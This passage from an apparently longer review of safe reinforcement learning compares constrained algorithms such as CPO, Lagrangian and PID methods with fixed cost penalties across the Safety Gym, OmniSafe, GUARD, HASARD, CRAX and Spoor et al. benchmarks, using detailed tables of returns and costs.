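Part of the change comes from differences in code. Ji and colleagues compared SafePO with two older libraries, one of them OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents. The table shows return relative to PPO and cost as a multiple of the limit, both averaged over four navigation tasks.

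| Library | CPO return | CPO cost | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.70 | 2.8 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18 | 2.5 | 0.26 | 0.8 |
| SafePO | 0.44 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.1 |

CPO exceeded the limit on all four tasks in all three libraries, so a mistake in one library is unlikely to fully explain the result. But the size of the excess depends heavily on the implementation. With OpenAI's version, CPO appears to get high returns without enforcing its limit. With SafePO, it gets the same return as TRPO-Lagrangian at a somewhat higher cost.

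OmniSafe, a library that shares many developers with SafePO, has results for six velocity tasks and eight navigation tasks. In the table below, TRPO-PID is TRPO with PID control of the penalty weight.

| Algorithm | Velocity tasks within limit | Navigation tasks within limit | Mean navigation return | Mean navigation cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 25.8 | 184.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 4.6 | 32.6 |
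| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| TRPO-PID | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 6.5 | 24.0 |
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 7.8 | 40.1 |
| PCPO | 6 of 6 | 1 of 8 | 5.9 | 42.8 |
| P3O | 4 of 6 | 0 of 8 | −0.1 | 50.3 |

On navigation, TRPO-Lagrangian earned about as much reward as CPO, and its cost was more than a quarter lower. The number of tasks within the limit understates its lead, because it missed the limit narrowly on three tasks, with costs of 25.1, 26.0 and 26.8, while CPO's lowest cost was 28.8. The counts are also noisy. On one Point task, PPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 25.8 with a standard deviation of 35, so another set of seeds could easily have put it under the limit.

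The best navigation results in OmniSafe's table came from a version of TRPO with early termination, which is neither a projection-based nor a Lagrangian method. It ends an episode once the cost reaches the limit. It met the limit on all 14 tasks and had a mean navigation return of 10.2. Its average cost was exactly 25 on five of the eight navigation tasks because the episodes stopped at that cost. This method is useful only if the designer can halt the robot safely when it reaches the limit.

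### Oscillation around the limit

Cost can swing widely during training even when its final average is near 25. Ji and colleagues sorted training results by how far cost was from the limit. Cost oscillated with both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, but PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training far above or far below the limit. Adding PID control to PPO-Lagrangian reduced the time it spent far above the limit, with similar returns.

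OmniSafe's *Case Study* describes four tasks similarly. It attributes PPO-Lagrangian's swings to the difficulty of choosing the weight's starting value and learning rate. It classes PPO-Lagrangian and CPO as "radical", meaning higher in both reward and cost, and P3O and PCPO as "conservative".

The library's own final results don't support those labels on navigation. P3O had a higher cost than PPO-Lagrangian on six of the eight tasks, and PCPO had a higher cost than CPO on five. The case study measures something different from the final results, since it covers whole training runs on only four tasks. It also excludes data more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could hide rare episodes with very high costs. P3O's costs had a standard deviation of 196 on one Point task.

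### A cost limit of zero

Two other studies set the limit to zero. In *GUARD*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) gave every algorithm the same TRPO core and network size, which makes the comparison cleaner, but they used only two seeds. Their robots included arms, a drone and several walking robots. In 18 of the tasks, the robot had to reach goals while avoiding either fixed hazards or "ghosts" that moved towards it.

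No algorithm reached zero cost on any of these tasks. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on 16 of them and a lower return on 17. With the Ant robot and fixed hazards, TRPO had a return of 59.4 and a cost of 8.0. CPO had a return of 60.2 and a cost of 8.1, so CPO's constraint made practically no difference. TRPO-Lagrangian cut the cost to 2.8, but its return fell to 35.0.

Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, found nearly the opposite. They compared their own algorithm, SB-TRPO, with ten constrained algorithms from SafePO on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds. SB-TRPO requires each update to achieve a set share, normally 75%, of the largest cost reduction possible within the trust region, and uses the rest of the step to improve reward. The table gives the return on five of the tasks, with the cost in brackets.

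| Algorithm | Point Goal | Car Goal | Car Push | Hopper | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 (42) | 2.6 (54) | −0.2 (34) | 890 (2.9) | 40 (6.5) |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 (17) | 0.29 (16) | −0.21 (6.3) | 160 (2.1) | 21 (6.3) |
| CPO | −1.5 (9.3) | −0.89 (13) | −1.4 (4.2) | 880 (0) | −3.8 (0.02) |
| P3O | 0.05 (36) | 0.73 (40) | 0.38 (28) | 110 (0.03) | 110 (0.2) |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 (18) | 2.1 (18) | 0.53 (14) | 860 (0) | 49 (0.9) |

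PPO-Lagrangian often collapsed to a poor return, poor safety or both. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO were much safer on the harder navigation tasks, but their agents barely attempted the tasks. A negative return on a Goal task means the robot ended up moving away from its goals. On Hopper, CPO's return was close to the highest in the table, and its cost was zero.

A cost limit of zero is difficult for Lagrangian methods. Because cost cannot fall below zero, the penalty weight can rise but never fall, as Wagner and colleagues point out, and the result depends heavily on the weight's starting value and how fast it grows. Wagner and colleagues ran the baselines with SafePO's default settings, which Ji and colleagues had tested at a limit of 25. For SB-TRPO, they chose the share of cost reduction after trying values between 60% and 90%. Comparisons among the baselines are therefore fairer than comparisons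 between them and SB-TRPO.

Wagner and colleagues also ran four of the baselines at a limit of 15, and the order of CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian reversed on Point Goal. At a limit of zero, 86% of CPO's episodes and 79% of TRPO-Lagrangian's had no violation. At a limit of 15, the figures were 69% for CPO and 82% for TRPO-Lagrangian.

### Why CPO misses its limit

Ray and colleagues attributed CPO's violations to approximation errors. CPO predicts cost using a linear estimate and a limited sample of episodes, and either can make the prediction wrong. Suppose the limit is 25 and the predictions are always 15 units too low. CPO will then settle on a policy with a predicted cost of 25 and an actual cost of 40. A Lagrangian method can make equally bad predictions, but it raises the penalty weight as long as measured cost is above the limit, so a constant prediction error cannot keep the cost at 40.

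This explanation fits the persistent overshoot in Safety Gym and OmniSafe, but Ray and colleagues inferred it from the results and did not measure the errors. Ji and colleagues also say that CPO's approximations can lead to bad updates, without testing how often this happens.

Wagner and colleagues measured one part of the error for SB-TRPO's updates. They compared the change in cost predicted by the linear estimate with the change that the full formula gave on the same sample of episodes, and the two agreed well. This is evidence against the linear estimate being the main source of the error, at least for updates like theirs. It does not rule out sampling noise, because a prediction can match the episodes it came from and still be wrong about new ones.

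They suspect that such noise and sparse costs partly explain why no algorithm became nearly perfectly safe on the harder tasks. A robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost, so the algorithm learns nothing from the near miss. The difference between velocity and navigation tasks fits this explanation. In OmniSafe's velocity tasks, PPO broke the speed limit at more than 90% of steps on four of the six robots, which gives an algorithm plenty of data on cost. CPO met its cost limit on all the velocity tasks in both libraries, but on only eight of the 28 navigation tasks.

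In the 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues partly addressed the problem of sparse costs by adding an estimate of future violations to the cost signal. Ray and colleagues left this estimate out of their version of CPO. That may be one reason their results differ from those of 2017, but they did not compare CPO with and without it.

CPO's very low returns at a limit of zero come instead from its recovery steps, which ignore reward. Wagner and colleagues measured the angle between CPO's updates and the direction that would increase reward fastest. On a task in which the Car agent drives in circles, the angle was mostly 90 degrees or more, so the updates left reward unchanged or reduced it.

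They also give a small example in which the harm is permanent. An agent earns reward by moving to a second state, where one action is safe and the other may incur a cost. The best policy moves there and takes the safe action. Starting from a random policy, CPO can reduce cost both by avoiding the second state and by taking the safe action more often there. It never becomes more likely to visit the second state than it was at the start, so it never learns the best policy.

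The GUARD results are puzzling given CPO's recovery step. CPO's cost on the Ant task was about 8 against a limit of zero, so it should have taken recovery steps for much of its training and learned little. Yet its reward was as high as TRPO's. This version of CPO may have underestimated how far it was from the limit and so rarely taken a recovery step.

### Is the order stable?

The table below compares TRPO-Lagrangian with CPO on the navigation tasks from Ji and colleagues and from OmniSafe, the 18 goal tasks in GUARD, and all seven tasks from Wagner and colleagues.

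| Source | Cost limit | TRPO-Lagrangian had lower cost | TRPO-Lagrangian had higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 25 | 11 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| OmniSafe | 25 | 7 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0 | 16 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| Wagner and colleagues | 0 | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The ranking of projection-based and Lagrangian methods changes from suite to suite. At a cost limit of zero it reverses completely, and the difference between the two versions of CPO probably matters more than the difference between the two families. At a limit of 25, the evidence favours TRPO-Lagrangian on navigation tasks, modestly in one library and clearly in the other, while projection-based methods are at least as reliable on velocity tasks. Projection-based methods do not win on both cost and return across the tasks of any suite.

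A fixed penalty therefore has to beat a well-run Lagrangian method, preferably one that uses PID control and the same underlying algorithm. Beating only CPO would be weaker evidence, because CPO often fails to meet its limit on navigation tasks and gets little reward when the limit is zero.

None of these benchmarks includes an ordinary fixed penalty, but P3O comes close to one in Wagner and colleagues' experiments. With a cost limit of zero, P3O penalises all cost, as a fixed penalty does. In the version they describe, the penalty weight rises steadily to a fixed maximum of 10. The early papers never tried a gradual penalty like this. P3O had a lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian on all seven tasks and a higher return on three, although Wagner and colleagues had not tuned its weight for any task.

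## How does an untuned fixed penalty fare on recent benchmarks?

Two newer benchmarks, HASARD and CRAX, compare constrained algorithms with an ordinary fixed penalty. Both call this baseline PPOCost, which is PPO trained on reward minus cost, with a penalty weight of 1.0 on every task. HASARD's developers chose that weight arbitrarily. They also ran PPOCost with weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 in a separate sweep, but compared only the 1.0 version with the constrained algorithms.

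PPOCost's results show what happens when a designer subtracts cost from reward without tuning the penalty weight. Neither comparison includes retraining with a weight adjusted to the limit, so neither can show how well a tuned weight would perform. The results do help explain why the arbitrary weight failed where it did.

### HASARD

HASARD, published in 2025, runs on a version of the game Doom, and the agent sees only first-person colour images. In Armament Burden it collects and delivers weapons, and incurs a cost for carrying too much. In Volcanic Venture it collects items on platforms surrounded by lava, and in Precipice Plunge it climbs down a cave, where long falls incur a cost. In Remedy Rush it gathers health items from among harmful items. In Collateral Damage and Detonator's Dilemma it uses explosives and must avoid hurting neutral characters.

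Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 18 settings. The higher levels add new mechanics as well as harsher parameter values. In Volcanic Venture, for example, the platforms stay still on level 1, change their layout at intervals on level 2 and also sway on level 3. The cost limit is 50 on the first three tasks and 5 on the others.

The developers trained each algorithm for 500 million steps with five seeds, but *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* plots archived training curves from three runs per algorithm. The table gives the return for each setting, with cost in brackets. PPOCost's return is the task reward before the penalty. PPO-PID is PPO with a PID controller that adjusts the penalty weight.

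| Task (limit) | Level | PPO | PPOCost | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden (50) | 1 | 9.7 (109.3) | 5.5 (3.7) | 7.5 (52.4) | 9.0 (49.8) | 8.6 (40.7) |
| | 2 | 4.2 (99.6) | 7.6 (6.2) | 4.5 (53.5) | 5.5 (50.3) | 5.3 (39.8) |
| | 3 | 2.0 (118.2) | 0.04 (0.05) | 2.0 (31.9) | 2.8 (33.9) | 2.6 (29.9) |
| Volcanic Venture (50) | 1 | 51.6 (172.9) | 30.7 (5.4) | 42.4 (52.0) | 45.2 (50.5) | 43.6 (46.1) |
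| | 2 | 38.3 (186.4) | 21.1 (3.9) | 26.1 (53.1) | 33.5 (50.4) | 32.4 (45.9) |
| | 3 | 42.2 (347.8) | 10.6 (14.8) | 22.8 (52.5) | 25.8 (49.0) | 24.9 (49.8) |
| Precipice Plunge (50) | 1 | 243.4 (475.6) | 237.7 (0.7) | 147.2 (45.0) | 231.5 (43.9) | 242.5 (176.4) |
| | 2 | 324.7 (608.1) | 162.0 (61.2) | 105.0 (52.4) | 162.2 (50.8) | 247.1 (178.6) |
| | 3 | 487.2 (894.2) | 15.4 (6.6) | 23.9 (35.0) | 54.0 (49.6) | 269.1 (428.7) |
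| Remedy Rush (5) | 1 | 50.8 (52.44) | 28.2 (6.75) | 36.4 (5.25) | 38.2 (4.90) | 37.9 (4.78) |
| | 2 | 61.9 (62.22) | 0.01 (0.03) | 28.8 (5.72) | 32.9 (5.15) | 31.9 (4.85) |
| | 3 | 53.2 (68.27) | 0.01 (0.02) | 8.0 (9.74) | 13.5 (5.14) | 14.3 (4.19) |
| Collateral Damage (5) | 1 | 78.6 (41.06) | 68.7 (24.04) | 29.1 (5.61) | 43.3 (5.03) | 46.5 (5.97) |
| | 2 | 53.6 (61.13) | 21.9 (8.19) | 18.9 (5.61) | 27.2 (5.12) | 27.4 (5.12) |
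| | 3 | 34.9 (84.44) | 3.9 (1.35) | 12.2 (5.29) | 14.5 (4.97) | 13.6 (4.12) |
| Detonator's Dilemma (5) | 1 | 29.7 (14.28) | 27.6 (8.45) | 21.5 (5.62) | 26.5 (5.25) | 29.6 (6.59) |
| | 2 | 40.1 (19.63) | 40.4 (15.56) | 19.6 (5.34) | 20.8 (4.92) | 25.5 (6.97) |
| | 3 | 49.4 (23.72) | 50.0 (19.79) | 19.3 (5.26) | 20.5 (4.87) | 26.7 (7.49) |

PPOCost met the limit in 11 of the 18 settings, against ten for P3O, nine for PPO-PID and three for PPO-Lagrangian. However, PPOCost did worse than these counts suggest. In the nine settings where PPO-PID missed the limit, it never exceeded it by more than 5%, whereas PPOCost's cost ranged from a thousandth of the limit to almost five times it. PPOCost met the limit most often on level 3, in five of six settings, but in two of those five its agent did practically nothing.

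The untuned fixed penalty had the highest return of any feasible policy in two settings. On level 1 of Precipice Plunge, it earned 98% of PPO's return with a cost of 0.7, compared with 476 for PPO. There is evidently a way down the cave that does almost no damage, and an agent penalized for every unit of cost has an incentive to find it, whereas a constrained algorithm gives little incentive to reduce cost once it is below 50.

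The other win was on level 2 of Armament Burden, where PPOCost earned more than PPO. An overloaded agent moves more slowly, so a penalty on overloading can also help with the task. The result is uncertain because PPOCost's return of 7.6 had a standard deviation of 5.4 across runs. That return was also less than half the average of 16.9 for human players, who incurred a cost of 31.5.

Neither win holds against a newer method. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduces PPO-SDLA, a Lagrangian method that computes a new penalty weight from each batch of episodes and can begin to penalise cost before the average reaches the limit. PPO-SDLA met the limit in all 18 settings and had the highest return of any feasible method in each. It earned 14.2 on level 2 of Armament Burden and 243.3 on level 1 of Precipice Plunge. The latter return was about 2% higher than PPOCost's,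 but PPO-SDLA incurred about 60 times as much cost.

### Wrong weight or failed training?

A fixed penalty can give a poor result for two reasons. The weight may be wrong for the limit, which a different weight would fix. Or training may have failed to find a good policy for the given weight, as seems to have happened with the ant in the 2017 CPO experiments.

The HASARD results allow a rough check of whether PPOCost's poor results come from its penalty weight or its training. With a weight of 1.0, PPOCost is trained to maximise return minus cost, a score that can also be calculated for every other policy in the table. If PPOCost's policy scores highest, the weight is the more likely cause. If another algorithm's policy scores higher, PPOCost's training missed a policy that does better on its own objective. PPOCost's policy scored highest in 11 of the 18 settings and was beaten in the other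 seven.

In Detonator's Dilemma, the penalty weight was too low to keep harm within the limit of 5. At that weight, PPOCost's policy scores 30.2 on level 3, while those of PPO and PPO-PID score 25.6 and 15.6, so the reward from causing more explosions outweighed the penalty for the added harm. PPO-PID's policy scores higher than PPOCost's only if the weight is above about 2.

In Volcanic Venture the weight was too high. On level 1, PPOCost's policy scores 25.3, while P3O's scores −2.6 even though it is feasible and earns much more reward. P3O's policy scores higher only at weights below about 0.32. These thresholds depend on how good the available policies are. With the better policies that PPO-SDLA found, they become about 1.8 for Detonator's Dilemma and 0.57 for Volcanic Venture. Either way, one weight could hardly have suited both tasks, even though they are from the same benchmark and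 have returns of similar size.

In Remedy Rush, by contrast, a weight of 1.0 was low enough for a skilled agent but probably too high for an unskilled one. On level 2, PPOCost's agent earned 0.01 and so scored about zero, while PPO-PID's policy scores 27.8 at the same weight and would beat inaction at any weight below 6.4. PPO's agent, which picks up items without regard to harm, scores −0.3 on level 2 and −15.1 on level 3. Standing still therefore scores better than collecting indiscriminately, and an agent that settles on standing still gets no more practice at telling the items apart.

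Tessler and colleagues proposed this early-training argument in 2018, and PPO-PID's training shows how a changing penalty weight can help. HASARD maps where the PPO-PID agent went on level 1 of Remedy Rush. The agent first wandered at random, then collected items greedily at high cost, then became too cautious and restricted its movements. After that it learned to collect items widely at low cost. The controller lowers the penalty during the cautious phase, which makes exploration worthwhile again.

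A moving weight does not fully remove the problem. In another HASARD experiment, PPO-PID reached a return of 6.7 after training for 300 million steps directly on level 3 of Remedy Rush. When the same number of steps was split equally among the three levels, starting with the easiest, it reached 18.8 and stayed within the limit. A fixed penalty might gain at least as much from starting on easier levels, but PPOCost was trained directly on each level.

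The collapse on level 3 of Armament Burden probably has a different cause, though it looks similar in the table. PPO-PID's policy there scores −31 at a penalty weight of 1.0, so inaction was the best choice among the policies in the table. A lower weight would have been the first thing to try.

### CRAX

The second benchmark, *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), has the same lead author as HASARD, Tristan Tomilin. It runs both the simulation and the training on a graphics processor, which made it practical to train every algorithm for 500 million steps with ten seeds. On the three tasks they timed, CRAX ran between 25 and 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium did at its fastest.

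CRAX has eight tasks at three levels, which makes 24 settings. A ball-shaped robot travels to goals, pushes a block or circles a point. A humanoid runs under a speed limit or walks beneath a low ceiling. A two-legged walker steps around hazards on a path, a six-legged robot must keep certain feet off the ground, and a two-jointed arm reaches for targets. The cost limit is 25 in every setting. An algorithm counts as safe in a setting if its average cost is below the limit, and the safe algorithm with the highest return wins the setting.

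| Algorithm | Safe, level 1 | Safe, level 2 | Safe, level 3 | Safe, all levels | Wins (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 25% | 12% | 0% | 12% | 2 |
| PPOCost | 88% | 38% | 25% | 50% | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 2 |
| PPO-PID | 100% | 50% | 88% | 79% | 1 |
| PPO-Sauté | 38% | 25% | 12% | 25% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 83% | 6 |
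| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 58% | 3 |

PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost allowance to what the agent observes. CRPO takes a step towards higher reward when cost is within the limit and a step towards lower cost when it is not.

On level 1 of CRAX, PPOCost and PPO-Lagrangian each stayed within the cost limit on seven of the eight tasks. PPO-Lagrangian's one failure had a cost of 25.3, while PPOCost's, on the block-pushing task Point Push, had a cost of 150.8. On the harder levels, PPOCost stayed within the limit on fewer tasks and PPO-Lagrangian did so on all of them. PPOCost's agents mostly kept earning reward on these levels while their costs grew, whereas in HASARD PPOCost met more limits at level 3 because its agents gave up on the task.

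PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 settings but won only two. P3O won eight, but one of those wins came on level 3 of the six-legged robot's task, where its return was 0.1 and PPO's was 15.6. The robot hardly moved under P3O or any of the other safe algorithms.

The fixed penalty does better in a direct comparison with PPO-Lagrangian, which adjusts its penalty weight throughout training. Of the 12 settings in which PPOCost was safe with its untuned weight, it had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian in five, and in four of those it also had a lower cost. On level 2 of Point Circle, for instance, PPOCost had a return of 82.8 and a cost of 9.3, against 64.5 and 24.2 for PPO-Lagrangian.

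### One weight for returns of 17 and 8,000

Returns vary widely across the CRAX tasks. On level 1, PPO earned 16.8 with the six-legged robot and 8,262 on Walker Pathway, the task with hazards on a path. At a cost of 25, the penalty is larger than the six-legged robot's return but about 0.3% of the Walker Pathway return.

Some of PPOCost's failures follow from this. On level 2 of the low-ceiling task, PPOCost had a return of 3,657 and a cost of 33.8, while P3O had a return of 2,311 and a cost of 4.5. P3O's policy would score higher only if the weight were above about 46. On level 3 of Point Circle, the safe policy that FOCOPS found would overtake PPOCost's at a weight of about 1.6. The obvious next step for a designer who saw either result would have been to raise the weight.

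In seven of the 12 unsafe settings, however, some constrained algorithm found a safe policy with a higher return and a lower cost than PPOCost's. Such a policy scores higher than PPOCost's at any positive penalty weight. On level 3 of Point Push, PPOCost had a return of 39.5 and a cost of 418, while FOCOPS had 40.8 and 24.3. At a weight of 1.0, those policies score about −379 and 17. The PPOCost agent would have earned more penalized reward by behaving as the FOCOPS agent did, but it did not learn to do so in training.

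Raising the weight might still help in these settings, but part of the gap is unrelated to how the algorithms handle cost. On level 2 of Point Goal, PPO was free to ignore hazards and earned a reward of 30.0, while FOCOPS avoided most of them and earned 73.3. PPO learned that task poorly at the settings used, and PPOCost has the same weakness because it is built on PPO. PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID, which share PPO's update, also earned less than PPO there. They are the fairer comparison for PPOCost because they add only a penalty weight that changes during training.

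PPOCost's single win is hard to explain by its penalty weight of 1.0. On level 3 of Walker Pathway, it had a return of 4,303 and a cost of 8.9, while the next best safe algorithm, P3O, had a return of 2,098. But PPO had a return of 11,025 and a cost of 36.7, so PPOCost gave up more than 6,700 units of return to reduce its penalty by about 28. CRAX multiplies rewards by 0.1 during training, which would make the effective weight 10 if costs were not scaled in the same way, but even that would be far too small to explain the lost return. Training probably went wrong for PPOCost too, though less badly than for the constrained algorithms.

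Another experiment supports that reading. Tomilin and colleagues started safe algorithms on level 3 from policies that PPO had trained without regard to cost. This improved on direct training on Walker Pathway, where directly trained agents were so cautious that they left much of their cost allowance unused. It didn't help on Point Goal, and on the reaching task every algorithm except FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit after the transfer.

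### How much room was left for a better weight?

Tomilin and colleagues tried different configurations of five constrained algorithms on three tasks, but they kept PPOCost's weight at 1.0. In the main table, however, each constrained algorithm uses one configuration for all 24 settings, so those algorithms were not adjusted for each task either. Unlike them, PPOCost had no way to respond to the limit during training. The comparison is a reasonable test of methods that a designer runs once without tuning, and it shows PPOCost to be clearly less reliable than PPO-Lagrangian.

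PPO is the same algorithm with a penalty weight of zero, so the table contains results for a second fixed penalty. PPO was safe in three settings, where the limit was loose enough for an agent trained without a penalty to meet it, and it won two of them. A designer willing to train more than once could choose the better of the two weights in each setting. That would give the fixed penalty three wins, the same number as CRPO and one more than PPO-Lagrangian, but it would not make any more settings safe.

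The Point Circle results give a clearer idea of what a weight between 0 and 1 could achieve. On level 2, PPO had a return of 127.2 and a cost of 98.8. An agent that used PPO's policy in one episode out of six and PPOCost's in the rest would have an average return of 90.2 and an average cost of 24.2. CRPO, the best safe algorithm on this level, had a return of 88.4 and a cost of 24.4. The mixture meets the constraint as a CMDP defines it, though few designers would want one episode in six to run at four times the limit. A single policy trained with an intermediate weight might do as well without such swings in cost.

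## What happens when the fixed penalty is tuned?

In the HASARD and CRAX comparisons, nobody adjusted PPOCost's weight after seeing the resulting cost. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a tuned fixed penalty in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They searched for a suitable weight on each task, then compared it with Lagrangian methods. The first version, from October 2025, covered four navigation tasks at one cost limit. The March 2026 revision, retitled *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, covers eight tasks at two limits each.

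In the revision, the tuned weight was the best feasible method in only two of 16 settings, mainly because its cost ended up far from the limit in the others. Where its cost was close to that of a Lagrangian method, its return was usually at least as high.

### From a sweep to a chosen weight

The eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium. Four are navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and four are velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant.

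Spoor and colleagues first trained PPO with 25 constant penalty weights between 0.1 and 10, each about 21% larger than the one before. They used ten seeds per weight and 35 million steps per run. They averaged each weight's return and cost over the last 5% of training, smoothed the results, and plotted return against cost to estimate the return-cost frontier.

The frontiers differ in shape as well as scale. On Button, the return rises at a fairly constant rate as the allowed cost increases. On Hopper, it rises steeply up to a cost of about 25, slowly from there to about 300, and then steeply again. A true frontier cannot have that shape, because mixing two policies can achieve any point on the straight line between them. The estimated curve therefore shows what the trained networks achieved, which on Hopper was less than the best possible return at some costs.

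To choose a weight for a given limit, Spoor and colleagues plotted cost against the weight and found the point where the smoothed curve crossed the limit. They did this for limits of 10 and 25 on the navigation tasks, and 25 and 400 on the velocity tasks. They then trained ten new runs at each chosen weight, which avoids the bias towards lucky runs that would come from picking the best results in the sweep.

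The study also included ten runs with the gradient update and ten with PID control for each combination of task and limit. It used 2,480 runs in total, 2,000 of them for the sweep.

At a limit of 25, the chosen weights range from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 tripled the chosen weight on Push but raised it by only a third on Circle. The weight for Hopper at a limit of 400 was 0.07, below the smallest weight in the sweep, so it must be an extrapolation.

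### Results in 16 settings

The table gives the average return with its standard deviation, followed by the average cost and its standard deviation in brackets. The last column shows the method with the highest return among those whose average cost was within the limit.

| Task | Limit | Chosen λ | Tuned fixed penalty | Gradient update | PID | Best feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 43.4 ± 3.4 (3.9 ± 2.6) | 42.4 ± 5.3 (9.6 ± 2.4) | 41.3 ± 5.1 (4.1 ± 4.0) | Fixed |
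| Circle | 25 | 0.80 | 45.2 ± 1.1 (4.8 ± 3.9) | 41.8 ± 10.3 (19.9 ± 7.7) | 46.1 ± 1.0 (23.4 ± 6.6) | PID |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 5.8 ± 2.8 (8.5 ± 4.8) | 6.6 ± 3.1 (9.1 ± 2.5) | 22.3 ± 1.6 (27.5 ± 2.1) | Gradient |
| Goal | 25 | 2.31 | 23.8 ± 0.9 (25.5 ± 1.8) | 22.8 ± 1.9 (25.5 ± 0.6) | 24.7 ± 0.7 (30.8 ± 2.0) | None |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 0.3 ± 0.6 (11.4 ± 2.1) | 0.5 ± 0.6 (7.8 ± 1.5) | 3.8 ± 1.0 (15.6 ± 4.3) | Gradient |
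| Button | 25 | 4.33 | 3.8 ± 1.1 (14.1 ± 4.9) | 5.6 ± 0.9 (26.7 ± 2.3) | 5.4 ± 1.6 (24.9 ± 8.4) | PID |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 0.9 ± 0.6 (11.9 ± 2.4) | 0.6 ± 0.4 (8.9 ± 3.7) | 2.0 ± 1.6 (10.7 ± 2.3) | Gradient |
| Push | 25 | 0.73 | 5.0 ± 3.5 (28.1 ± 5.9) | 4.4 ± 2.1 (25.4 ± 2.4) | 5.5 ± 2.8 (20.4 ± 3.3) | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 1,292 ± 604 (6.3 ± 6.3) | 1,683 ± 38 (24.5 ± 6.2) | 1,444 ± 510 (26.6 ± 15.7) | Gradient |
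| Hopper | 400 | 0.07 | 1,980 ± 623 (429 ± 199) | 1,683 ± 141 (358 ± 35) | 1,713 ± 160 (347 ± 45) | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 2,669 ± 61 (3.0 ± 3.8) | 3,128 ± 77 (22.6 ± 5.6) | 3,132 ± 82 (29.8 ± 12.7) | Gradient |
| Walker2d | 400 | 0.53 | 4,334 ± 1,189 (410 ± 319) | 3,400 ± 418 (382 ± 59) | 4,089 ± 611 (418 ± 25) | Gradient |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 2,862 ± 67 (4.8 ± 3.0) | 2,746 ± 541 (22.3 ± 15.1) | 2,965 ± 87 (16.8 ± 28.3) | PID |
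| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 4,089 ± 1,972 (284 ± 428) | 2,940 ± 534 (315 ± 191) | 3,366 ± 818 (387 ± 62) | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | −2,602 ± 6,697 (0.5 ± 1.0) | 3,387 ± 23 (27.8 ± 5.0) | 3,332 ± 73 (18.6 ± 7.6) | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 4,023 ± 982 (506 ± 296) | 2,727 ± 1,055 (323 ± 163) | 2,204 ± 4,392 (377 ± 132) | Gradient |

The gradient update met the limit in 12 settings, and the fixed weight and PID in nine each. Among the methods that met the limit, the gradient update was best in seven settings, PID in six and the fixed weight in two. No method met the limit on Goal at 25.

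Many of these results could be due to chance. The fixed weight exceeded the limit in seven settings and the gradient update in four, each time by less than one standard deviation of the method's cost. The only violations larger than the variation between seeds were PID's, on Goal at both limits and on Button at 10.

The returns are also noisy. Among the nine settings where the fixed weight was feasible, its clearest loss is on Walker2d at 25, where the gradient update's return was 459 higher, about six times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations. PID's leads on Button and HalfCheetah at 25 are slightly larger than one standard deviation, but they are probably real because an average over ten seeds is about three times as precise as a single run. In the other six settings, including both of the fixed weight's wins, the fixed weight and the best Lagrangian method differ by less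 than the larger standard deviation.

On Hopper and Ant at a limit of 25, though, the large spread in the fixed weight's returns is itself a drawback. On Hopper, its returns had a standard deviation of 604, compared with 38 for the gradient update. On Ant, its returns averaged −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, which suggests that some runs failed outright. PID had a similar problem on Ant at a limit of 400.

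An acceptable average can also hide unsafe runs. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, the fixed weight won with an average cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Because cost cannot be negative, a standard deviation that large means at least one of the ten runs had a cost above 850, more than twice the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that individual runs are more likely to satisfy the real one.

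### Why the fixed weight missed its target

With the gradient update, the average cost was between 78% and 111% of the limit in every setting. With the tuned weight, it ranged from 2% to 127% of the limit. At a limit of 25, the tuned weight gave an average cost of 4.75 on Circle, 2.96 on Walker2d and 0.52 on Ant.

Spoor and colleagues note that the retrained policies still lie near the frontier, and they attribute the small remaining distances to smoothing. Smoothing may also explain why cost was so often far below the limit. Suppose four successive weights give costs of 100, 25, 5 and 1, and each point on the smoothed curve is the average of a point and its two neighbours. The smoothed costs at the second and third weights are then about 43 and 10. The smoothed curve crosses a limit of 25 about halfway between those weights, where the actual cost is about 14. In general, smoothing a curve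 that drops steeply and then levels off raises it near the bend, so the weight chosen for a low limit is too large.

The velocity tasks have curves of this kind. On Walker2d, raising the weight from 0.53 to 1.19 cut the average cost from 410 to 3. With a cost limit of 25, the chosen weight kept the average cost below 7 on all four velocity tasks.

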